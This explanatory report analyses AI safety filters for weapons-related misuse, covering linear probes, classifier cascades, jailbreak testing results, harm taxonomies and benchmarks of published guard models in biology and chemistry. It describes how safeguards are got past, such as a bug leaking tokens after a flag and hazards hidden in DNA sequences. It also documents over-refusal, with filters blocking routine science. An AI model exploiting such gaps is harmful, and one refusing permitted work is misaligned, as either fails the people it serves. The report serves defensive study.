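A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes the main model's activations as input. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

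*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*

*p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ))

Here *a*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The sum *z*ₜ is the logit, and *p*ₜ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and higher logits give higher probabilities.

If a probe had three activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1, 0.5 and −2 and a constant of 0.5, the logit would be 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. A real probe uses far more activations. A probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that Cunningham and colleagues use as an illustration, would take in about 188,000 activations per token. That requires about 377,000 arithmetic operations, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the approximately 8 billion needed by a separate classifier with 4 billion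 parameters.

Training consists of finding good values for *w* and *b*, and two problems complicate it.

A single odd token can produce a high logit in a harmless answer. The researchers therefore average the logits over 16 tokens, so the probe reacts only to a sustained signal. In live use, they replace this with a running average, so the system has to store only one number between tokens.

The other problem is that each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges can have the same harmless opening before one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would treat the opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which would push the probe's score for that opening towards 0.5.

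To avoid this, the researchers give more weight in training to tokens with high logits. With *z̄*ₜ for the averaged logit at token *t*, the weight of that token is:

e^(*z̄*ₜ) / (the sum of e^(*z̄*) over all tokens in the exchange)

If three tokens in a harmful exchange have averaged logits of −4, −4 and 2, the last one gets 99.5% of the weight. The probe can then rate the first two as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on the worst false alarm. This weighting suits a filter that stops an answer after a single high score.

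The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract CBRN information. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, a better result than that of the small classifier from the cascade and almost as good as that of the large one. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. This is a serious drawback for working scientists and a reason not to let a probe block requests on its own.

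### Combining the probe with a classifier

In the final 2026 system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small Claude Haiku 4.5 model. The system then combines the two logits:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

A strongly negative score from the classifier can outweigh a mild false alarm from the probe. Suppose the probe returns a logit of 1, as in the example above. If the classifier returns −3, indicating a harmless exchange, the combined logit is −0.8, or a probability of 0.31. If the classifier returns 2, the combined logit is 1.45, or a probability of 0.81. With an invented threshold of 0.5, the system would allow the first exchange and block the second.

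Combining two classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. On the attack data, the probe's scores agreed less with the large classifier's than the small classifier's did, and pairing the probe with the large classifier stopped more attacks than pairing the small classifier with the large one. The researchers chose the best weights on the same data they used for testing, which can inflate results. Equal weights did almost as well, though, so the inflation was probably small.

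Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output.

The four designs compare as follows, with the cost of the separate classifiers set to 100:

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
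| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with linear probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier alone. According to Anthropic, it adds roughly 1% to computing when it protects Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers. Much of the saving comes from the probe, which passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier.

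The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on it. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' rate of 0.38%. But the drop is about a third when compared with the separate classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested, which had a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic. The cascade without a probe had a slightly lower refusal rate than the final system.

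The refusal rate among scientists can be much higher than the average over all traffic. Suppose the system refused 0.05% of all requests, 1% of requests concerned biology or chemistry, and all the refusals fell on those requests. The system would then refuse one science request in twenty.

Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody obtained answers to all eight questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

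This is the best result of the four, but it is based on a single vulnerability. A second would have doubled the rate to about 0.010 per thousand attempts, slightly worse than the exchange classifier's. The evidence that the final system uses much less compute is far stronger than the evidence that it is safer than the two designs before it.

The results also depend on the choice of questions. In the 2025 expert test, only four reports contained an acceptable answer to the question whose answer was hardest to extract, while more than 30 did for the easiest. A real attacker might need answers that are easier to extract than the eight in the test. The measure also leaves out attacks that yield only one or two dangerous answers.

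### From the test to the released product

A classifier can also perform differently in a product than in a test. Anthropic warned in 2025 that the classifiers it was deploying might be less robust than those in the public challenge, because they were smaller and tuned to produce fewer false positives. It also expected attackers to adapt as such filters became common. To compensate, the company monitors public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, pays for reports of new ones and runs slower, more powerful classifiers on past conversations. It says it can often fix a weakness within one to ten days.

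Faults in the surrounding software can defeat a good classifier. During the 2025 expert test, one participant's apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

A much larger gap became public in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers for biological weapons did not run on these contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Jailbreak testing would not have revealed this, because the classifiers weren't switched on.

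Anthropic's newer models have broader filters than the system in the 2026 paper. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes the existing blocking classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, plus new ones that react to biology and chemistry as topics. Anthropic put robustness and coverage ahead of precision so that it could release the model sooner. It estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 2026 paper's 0.05%, since a session can contain many requests and the safeguards also cover cybersecurity. Still, a rate near 5% would mean far more interruptions than the paper reported.

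The system card rates the remaining risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons as "low but still not negligible". It is more specific about the cybersecurity safeguards, which it describes as extremely difficult but not impossible to break. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but this statement also appears in a discussion of cybersecurity. The updated safeguards caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, and Anthropic was still working to improve robustness and reduce false positives.

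Anthropic's latest release still depends on its classifiers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. A universal jailbreak for Fable 5.2's biology filters would therefore give an attacker something close to the biology capabilities of Mythos 5.2, except for any ability the model lost because of the jailbreak.

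## Which harms do the filters target, and where does science fit in?

A classifier applies its developer's definition of harm, and these definitions differ greatly on weapons. Several widely used moderation filters have no category for mass-casualty weapons, while Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 covered most of biology and chemistry at launch.

Suppose a brewer asks a chatbot how to grow a small sample of yeast into enough for a full tank of beer. Breweries do this routinely, but making some biological weapons also involves growing a microorganism in quantity. Whether a filter blocks the question depends on how its developer defined the category of content to block.

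### General-purpose filters

OpenAI's *Moderation* lists 13 categories for the company's free moderation service, the moderation endpoint. Of these, 11 concern harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and depictions of violence. The other two cover advice on how to commit illicit acts. "Illicit" covers such advice in general, such as how to shoplift, and "illicit/violent" covers advice that also refers to violence or to procuring a weapon. A request for help with a nerve agent and a request for help buying a gun for a robbery would both fit "illicit/violent". Laboratory instructions that don't mention a crime or a weapon may fit neither category.

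OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives each category an accuracy score, from 0 to 1, that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. The model scores 0.950 for sexual content and 0.875 for violence, but only 0.725 for illicit/violent. Harm in a text's wording may be easier to detect than harm in how the text could be used. The scores also depend on how common each kind of content was in the test data, so the gap is only suggestive evidence of this.

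Microsoft sorts content on its Foundry cloud platform into four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and rates its severity as safe, low, medium or high. The violence category includes weapons, and instructions for a violent act that could cause mass harm are rated medium. Violent terms in a scientific, medical or educational context are rated safe, so the filter never blocks them. This rule protects ordinary scientists, but it could also let through a dangerous method written like a textbook. Amazon's equivalent also has no category for mass-casualty weapons. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* lists hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct, which includes information about criminal activity.

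Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes published guard models with six harm categories. The closest to weapons is "Dangerous Content", whose examples are firearms, explosive devices, terrorism and suicide. Its definition begins broadly, with content that harms oneself or others, so it could in principle cover a biological weapon. Whether the models would flag a request for one depends on how well they generalise from their training examples. A later version for images has only three categories, according to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, and again none is specific to mass-casualty weapons.

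The main exception is the hazard list that MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses in its safety benchmark AILuminate. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines the list's 12 categories, one of which is "Indiscriminate Weapons (CBRNE)", where the E stands for explosives. Meta based the categories of its guard model Llama Guard 4 on this list, and Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* repeats the core of the weapons definition word for word.

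| System | Categories | Own category for mass-casualty weapons? | Exact or closest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 13 | No | "Illicit/violent": advice on illicit acts that refers to violence or procuring a weapon |
| MLCommons hazard list | 12 | Yes | Answers that "enable, encourage, or endorse the creation of indiscriminate weapons" |
| Meta's Llama Guard 4 | 14 | Yes | The same words, with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons as examples |
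| Google's *ShieldGemma* | 6 | No | "Dangerous Content": content harming oneself or others, such as help building explosive devices |
| Microsoft's Foundry filter | 4 | No | "Violence": language about physical harm, including descriptions of weapons |

The yeast question fits none of these categories, so all five systems should treat it as harmless.

A filter with a weapons category may still miss weapons content. In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe English answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. These are averages over 13 categories, and Meta gives no separate figure for weapons.

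### What a weapons category allows

Under the MLCommons definition, an answer may describe indiscriminate weapons and even how people created them, so a history of chemical warfare passes. An answer fails if it enables, encourages or endorses making such weapons.

Ghosh and colleagues give the people who label answers further guidance for borderline cases. Labellers judge the answer, using the request only as context, and tend to treat truly ambiguous cases as harmless. An answer may contain common knowledge that is too general to act on. A chatbot usually gets the same leeway as a search engine, but not always, because the internet also contains bomb-making recipes. Even if the user shows no bad intent, an answer counts as harmful if it goes beyond common knowledge and so enables something dangerous. It can do this by giving secret or obscure facts, or by assembling public facts into a plan.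 The rule about assembly matters a great deal for science, where much of the dangerous knowledge is already public but scattered.

Meta's wording for Llama Guard 4 keeps the part of the definition that covers what is forbidden but omits the description of acceptable answers. Anthropic found a list of acceptable content essential for limiting wrongful refusals, so the omission could cause more of them, unless Llama Guard learned the distinction from its training examples.

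Developers can also rewrite the categories, so two products that both use Llama Guard may enforce different rules. One version in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* forbids only content that "enables the creation of weapons of mass destruction". An answer that praised a nerve gas programme without helping it would break the standard definition but not this one.

The benchmark is a fairly easy test of these rules. Its official set has 1,000 prompts per category, each a single question from a user who asks outright or uses a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None of these prompts represents an expert attacker.

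The list also doesn't account for how capable a model is. Ghosh and colleagues designed it to classify content, not to assess the risk of actual harm, so the same rule applies to a model that knows little chemistry and to one that could really help an attacker. They present the list as a minimum standard and expect some companies to be stricter.

### Filters based on threat models

Developers of the most capable models run separate filters for the most dangerous subjects. They decide what these filters cover by using a threat model, which describes who might attack, what help they would need and how much damage they could do.

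Anthropic introduced its May 2025 filter mainly to stop novices. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company could no longer rule out that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education develop CBRN weapons. Anthropic concentrated on biology because a virus can spread far beyond its first victims, and because cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits had made materials easier to obtain.

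The company had tested this threat model in trials where people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to the participants who could use Claude without its safeguards than to those who had only the internet. The Claude users' plans also contained far fewer critical failures. There was much less evidence from real laboratory work. In a 2024 pilot with eight people and basic protocols, Anthropic found no sign that Claude helped, although everyone did surprisingly well, including those without it.

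The 2025 filter blocked what the company called "a narrow class of potentially harmful information", so the brewer's question would very likely have passed. A narrow filter makes some sense against novices, because they would probably need so much guidance that many of their questions would be clearly about weapons.

With the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic widened the filter to most requests about biology and chemistry. It gave two reasons:

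- **More capable attackers.** The company was now concerned about well-resourced groups that might want help with highly risky biological research. Such a group could presumably hire trained biologists, whose questions might look much like those of any other research team.
- **More capable models.** Models had become better at real scientific tasks, so even help that never mentioned a weapon could be valuable to an attacker.

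As evidence of this capability, Anthropic described a test with adeno-associated viruses, which scientists use to carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for this task, yet those of Fable 5's class outperformed sophisticated models built specifically for proteins. Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. It also noted that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result is evidence about only one step of a design project.

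Both reasons support a wider filter than the one from 2025, but they don't explain why it was wide enough to catch a question about brewer's yeast. It was that wide because Anthropic wanted a safe release soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Anthropic offered no separate evidence about chemistry.

Anthropic based Fable 5's hacking filter on a similar argument. Models of this class can carry out several stages of a cyberattack in a row, from scouting a network to moving through it, so Anthropic designed the filter to cover offensive tasks in general as well as the exploitation of software flaws. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on such tasks with the filter on, but the tests did not include attempts to evade the filter.

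Another filter targets distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own model. The answers themselves may be harmless, but Anthropic included this filter because a copied model could reach the public without safeguards. None of the general-purpose lists covers this danger.

### The nuclear classifier

A company can't define nuclear risks well on its own, because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret. Its staff may not know which technical details are dangerous, and the people who do know may not be allowed to tell them. Anthropic therefore built its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

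The partnership began in April 2024, when NNSA staff started testing in a top secret environment whether Claude 3 Sonnet would share dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in one before.

After a year of such tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could access, so it excludes anything more highly classified. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and announced it on August 21, 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported.

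Because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

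The classifier detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since all the errors were missed weapons prompts, the share of harmful prompts in the test, *h*, follows from these figures:

5.2% × *h* = 3.8%

This makes *h* about 73%, so only about 80 prompts in a set of 300 would have been harmless. Even with no errors on those 80, the true false-positive rate could be nearly 4% at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would cause many wrongful flags in real use, where the great majority of nuclear conversations are presumably harmless.

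The classifier produced some false positives once Anthropic began using it to monitor a percentage of Claude traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A further automated step then summarised several flagged conversations together and correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is a useful check that the system works, but the testers used deliberately suspicious prompts, which are easier to catch than an attacker's careful ones.

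Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. The method would be harder to copy in biology, where much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers and no single agency controls it. Secrecy keeps the indicators from attackers, but it also prevents independent researchers from judging whether they are the right ones.

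### Topic, detail and action

A developer can define a harmful category by the topic of a request, by how much practical detail the answer contains, or by the action the user wants help with. A filter could flag the brewer's request under any of these definitions.

A **topic** rule might block everything about growing microorganisms. A classifier can apply it fairly reliably because it only has to identify the subject, not judge how dangerous the answer would be. But the rule blocks the brewer along with the attacker, and it can miss a dangerous request that seems to belong to another subject. Fable 5's launch filter for biology was largely a topic rule, so the brewer would probably have got an answer from the weaker model. In OpenAI's two-stage monitor, the yeast question would instead go on to the second model.

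A rule about **detail** allows general explanations and blocks working instructions. The brewer could learn that yeast needs sugar and oxygen to multiply, but not the quantities, temperatures and times needed for brewing. The rule treats every precise protocol as suspicious, whatever it produces. It can also let through a dangerous answer that is short. An expert who already knows two ways to do something dangerous might only need to know which one works.

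A rule about **action** blocks help with particular activities, such as buying, producing or modifying something. It allows textbook questions, such as how yeast reproduces, because answering them doesn't help the user produce anything. Anthropic's rules for chemical weapons forbid help with scaling up production, but a filter that applied this to any product would block vaccine factories and a brewer who wants to grow more yeast. To be useful, the rule also has to specify what the user is producing.

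The requested action can also make a harmless term dangerous. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from finance, where a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk. Explaining haircuts is harmless, but a request for ways to hide large ones may be a step towards fraud. The researchers argue that a general guard model could miss this because it doesn't recognise the financial meaning. They trained their own model partly on requests built around 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law. They didn't include chemistry, but its technical vocabulary presents the same difficulty.

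Even with the right vocabulary, people can disagree about which actions are harmful. One example that Choi and colleagues label as harmful is a question about arbitrage betting, which exploits differences in odds between bookmakers. They acknowledge in their explanation that this isn't always illegal.

The MLCommons standard combines all three kinds of rule. Its topic is indiscriminate weapons, the main forbidden action is enabling someone to create one, and the guidance on common knowledge limits the detail. Under this standard the brewer gets a full answer, including temperatures. But applying it takes much more knowledge than recognising a subject. The classifier has to identify the organism and judge what the method could produce and how much of the answer is common knowledge. If the brewer writes only "my culture", even a microbiologist could not tell from that message whether it was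 yeast.

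## Do published guard models recognise hazards in technical text?

Many companies that build products on language models use a guard model trained and published by another organisation instead of training their own filters. These models detect insults, threats and openly criminal requests fairly well, but they do worse on specialist language. In some biology and chemistry tests, they blocked ordinary requests about as often as dangerous ones.

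### How a guard model works

Suppose a supplier of laboratory equipment adds a chatbot to its website. Before a customer's question reaches the main model, the supplier's software sends the guard model the conversation so far and a policy describing the forbidden content. The guard model returns a verdict, sometimes with a category or a score, and the supplier decides how to respond, for example by blocking the question. The software can run the same check on the main model's answer.

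Guard models are usually much smaller than the models they protect, so the check is fast and takes little compute. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists guard models with between 0.5 billion and 20 billion parameters. Their training sets range from about 10,500 examples for ShieldGemma to 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 model.

Some guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, learn a fixed list of harms during training and may apply unfamiliar categories badly if a developer edits the list. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested several guard models with a new list of 15 categories. Llama Guard 3 still separated safe from unsafe text with 70% accuracy, but it rarely assigned the right category.

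Other guard models are given a policy each time they run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier is never given the policy and infers the rules from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rules means retraining it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer supplies a written policy along with the text, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The equipment supplier could therefore change its rules by editing the policy.

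OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of its launches, a similar internal tool used up to 16% of total computing.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports a test that applied several policies to each text and counted a model as correct only if its verdict was right under every one. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, the smaller version 43.6% and OpenAI's internal tool 52.2%. OpenAI trained both published versions without additional biological data. OpenAI warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, so developers can't fully rely on it as an explanation.

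Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, also accepts a written policy but skips the reasoning. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single list of harms suits every product, since the same text can be fine in a cybersecurity tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. The developer asks a yes-or-no question about the text, such as whether it promotes violence. The model computes a logit for each answer, and the software converts the two into a score:

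score = e^(*z*yes) / (e^(*z*yes) + e^(*z*no))

If the logit is 1 for "yes" and 3 for "no", the score is 0.12, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the text passes. The model runs much faster than gpt-oss-safeguard because it produces only one word.

### Why everyday training data is not enough

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes about 54 million training examples, most of them from public collections on safety, toxicity, hate speech, jailbreaks and similar subjects. To teach the model to follow new policies, the developers also had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one, such as a rule on violence but not one on kidnapping. Adding these examples raised the F1 score on a validation set of unfamiliar policies from 61.1% to 84.4%.

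The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the final test of unfamiliar policies, Shieldstral had an F1 score of 91.3% and the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard had 94.1%. F1 combines recall and precision, so a filter with 90% recall and 45% precision would score 60%. But the policies mostly concerned everyday harms, and one of the 73 detailed categories in Shieldstral's generated training data covers indiscriminate weapons. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* warns that reliability varies between subjects that the training data covers unevenly and can fall on very long documents.

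Guard models can become less accurate when the source of the text changes even slightly. Mo and colleagues trained several guard models on conversations from seven collections and tested them on two others. On the new collections, the F1 score for unsafe text fell from 90.5% to 66.1% for Llama Guard 3 and from 91.3% to 36.9% for one version of Qwen3Guard. Overall accuracy fell much less, so part of the drop may reflect a smaller share of unsafe text in the new collections. Still, the new collections contained ordinary chatbot requests and general moderation examples, which are presumably much more like the training data than a laboratory protocol is.

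One possible reason is that guard models learn shortcuts. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, point out that the usual training rewards a model only for predicting the verdict, so it can succeed by reacting to a few telling phrases. In one example, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving it within the prompt could reverse the result. Their alternative method compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text. It produced better-calibrated scores than Qwen3Guard, though they tested it on general safety data.

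Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) found in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* that vocabulary also matters. They trained two small classifiers on the same 600 prompts, half asking for toxin designs and half for harmless proteins. One started from a model trained on biomedical papers, and the other from a model trained on general text. Both caught more than 97% of new toxin prompts and blocked about 1% of harmless protein prompts.

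The difference appeared on ordinary biology exam questions, so a test with only the protein prompts would not have shown it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 94.0% on the exam questions without a filter, 93.2% with the biomedical classifier and 55.5% with the general one. A filter on requests can lower the score only by blocking questions, so the general classifier must have blocked about 40% of those that Gemini would have answered correctly.

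### A test in finance, medicine and law

Choi and colleagues built the guard model ExpGuard around technical terms, so it offers a more direct test of specialist language. For each term, they had GPT-4o write harmful requests, and they made harmless ones from Wikipedia articles. Three other language models labelled the examples, and the researchers kept only those that at least two models put in the same category. The test set has 2,275 examples: 964 from finance, 771 from medicine and 540 from law.

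These are the F1 scores for classifying requests:

| Filter | Finance | Medicine | Law | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 94.1% | 91.2% | 94.6% | 93.3% |
| WildGuard | 84.8% | 81.0% | 88.0% | 84.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 71.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 2.4% | 38.5% | 11.8% | 17.3% |
| Microsoft's filter | 6.0% | 21.7% | 18.7% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

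ShieldGemma scored 17.3% here, far below its 68.4% average on six general benchmarks. Some of the lowest scores may be due more to differences in what counts as harmful than to trouble with technical vocabulary. For example, ExpGuard counts unqualified professional advice as harmful, and a filter without that category would let such advice through even if it handled the terminology well.

To measure what the specialist examples contributed, the researchers trained ExpGuard again without them. Its score on requests fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, still slightly above WildGuard's, while its score on answers fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%. The drop was probably smaller for answers because they spell out what a technical term in the request only implies.

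ExpGuard had an advantage over the other guard models because its training and test examples came from the same process. People with professional experience checked only the finance labels, the test is in English, and most of the other models date from 2023 or 2024. A test of these three subjects also cannot show how well a guard model would detect a request for help with a pathogen.

Another medical test, reported in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), had very different results. Small versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful queries. Llama Guard wrongly blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical queries, and ShieldGemma 1.3%. The prompts and model sizes differed from those in the ExpGuard test, so a model's score on one set of specialist questions is a poor guide to its performance on another.

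### Tests in biology and chemistry

Quan and colleagues also tested published guard models on 631 requests to design toxins. They placed each guard in front of a Llama model that refused almost nothing by itself. Llama Guard 3 raised the refusal rate to 84%, while ShieldGemma raised it to only 25%. Llama Guard 3 blocked 11% of harmless protein requests, and ShieldGemma blocked 9%.

Checking the answers may be even harder when they contain protein sequences instead of sentences. The researchers asked five language models to identify dangerous sequences. The best of them flagged only 17.5% of those that specialised software rated as plausible toxins. The software's ratings are predictions, since nobody made or tested the proteins.

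A few days after Shieldstral came out, LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reported a harder test of six guard models. LatchBio sells software to biologists, so it has a commercial interest in filters that don't block ordinary research. The company took 33 hazardous and 40 routine tasks from its own benchmark, BioSecBench-Refusal, and put the accompanying data, such as DNA sequences and tables, directly into the prompt. Each guard classified every task three times, and the majority verdict counted.

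Shieldstral gave the routine tasks an average danger score of 0.072 and the hazardous ones 0.005. If someone picked one task of each kind at random, the hazardous one would score higher only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. No threshold could fix this. The setting that caught the most hazards caught 24% of them and blocked more than half of the routine tasks.

The guards often blocked routine tasks that mentioned a familiar disease or a controversial technology. Five of the six blocked a genetic toolkit for *Salmonella* and a project to control malaria by altering mosquitoes, and four blocked an Ebola diagnostic test. LatchBio suspects that the names alone triggered the blocks, which would fit the shortcut explanation.

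The labels were often wrong as well. Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons label 34 times to routine research and three times to hazardous tasks. It usually labelled the hazards it caught "Code Interpreter Abuse", possibly because the prompt contained a script or a sequence file. Qwen3Guard labelled the malaria project "Sexual Content". WildGuard sometimes repeated itself endlessly on long DNA sequences instead of giving a verdict.

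In its reasoning, gpt-oss-safeguard classified the work as legitimate in 84% of its runs on hazardous tasks. In one case it accepted a description of the work as crop improvement without analysing the genetic material. It identified the malaria project's purpose as defensive but still blocked the project, because LatchBio's policy allowed defensive work only if it gave no meaningful help towards a weapon. LatchBio tried only one policy, and different wording might have let the project through.

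In *ChemGuard-MS*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in chemistry. They sent three guard models requests about 13 risky compounds and 13 control compounds, varying the wording and language in 16 ways. The table below shows the results from all three tests. A filter that blocked requests at random would have about the same figure in both columns.

| Test | Guard model | Hazardous requests blocked | Ordinary requests blocked |
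|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin design (Quan and colleagues) | Llama Guard 3 | 84% | 11% |
| Toxin design | ShieldGemma | 25% | 9% |
| Biology tasks with data (LatchBio) | Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| Biology tasks with data | gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Biology tasks with data | NVIDIA's Nemotron | 9% | 12% |
| Chemistry requests (Shao and colleagues) | Llama Guard | 26% | 34% |
| Chemistry requests | gpt-oss-safeguard | 9% | 7% |
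| Chemistry requests | NVIDIA's Nemotron | 1% | 1% |

Llama Guard 3's result on toxin design is the only one that comes close to being useful. The prompts in that test described the toxin's function in words, which a guard model can detect. In LatchBio's tasks the danger was often in a DNA sequence or behind a harmless description, and in the chemistry test it depended on the compound. A biologist would normally look up an unknown sequence in a database, but these guard models have no tools for doing that.

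The LatchBio test had only 73 tasks, so even Llama Guard 4's lead over random blocking falls just short of statistical significance. The chemistry results depended heavily on how the test was set up. In a separate experiment, gpt-oss-safeguard blocked every request presented as academic work, whether the compound was risky or ordinary.

Neither test measures the large AI companies' private filters, such as OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra. LatchBio also tested only checks on requests. A check on the answer might have caught some of the hazards, so LatchBio's title claims more than the evidence supports.

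### Screening the molecule and the action separately

Shao and colleagues also tested whether the main models would refuse without a guard. They asked 22 models about 100 risky compounds and 200 ordinary ones, with separate requests to identify each compound, describe its function, help make or obtain it, and suggest similar compounds. People labelled the responses. The models gave substantial help with making or obtaining the risky compounds in 74.8% of cases, and the ordinary ones in 90.5%.

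Models helped with making or obtaining a compound about as often whether or not they had mentioned its legal status while identifying it. The rate was 73.2% when they had and 77.8% when they had not, a gap too small to be statistically reliable. Rates for individual models ranged from 10% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to between 94% and 100% for the Claude models. This doesn't show that Anthropic's weapons filters failed, because the compounds studied were mainly medicines and recreational drugs.

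The proposed system, ChemGuard-MS, has one part that assesses the compound and another that classifies what the user wants to do with it. The first part covers what the user is making, which a rule based on action alone does not.

For the compound, the system checks official registries and calculates four scores. They measure its similarity to regulated compounds in structure and in physical properties, and its predicted biological activity according to two different models. The system then compares each score with those of ordinary reference compounds:

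*p* = (1 + number of reference compounds scoring at least as high) / (1 + total number of reference compounds)

If 65 of 6,528 reference compounds score at least as high, *p* is about 0.01, so the score is unusual. The system adds the negative logarithms of the four *p* values, which gives a high total when several scores are unusual. It flags the compound if the total passes a threshold that about 5% of ordinary compounds would exceed.

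A small language model sorts the requested action into one of four classes: describing a compound, protecting people from it, making or transforming it, and acquiring it. It classifies each request twice, in plain and in academic wording. The system then combines the two kinds of evidence:

| Requested action | Compound flagged | Compound not flagged | Evidence incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe or protect | Allow | Allow | Allow |
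| Make or acquire | Block | Allow | Hold for review |

ChemGuard-MS allows questions about protection from any chemical, such as which gloves a warehouse worker should wear when cleaning up a highly toxic one. A filter that reacted only to the compound's name would refuse this question, although the answer could prevent an injury. ChemGuard-MS would block a request to make the same chemical, but allow a request to make an ordinary one.

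The test covered 82 compounds that US authorities began to regulate after 2016 and 410 ordinary compounds. The system blocked 93.9% of requests to make or acquire the regulated compounds and held the rest for review. It allowed 98.3% of requests for description or protection, including all those about protection. All the wrongly restricted requests came from two templates, which asked for help with approval forms or with editing a text.

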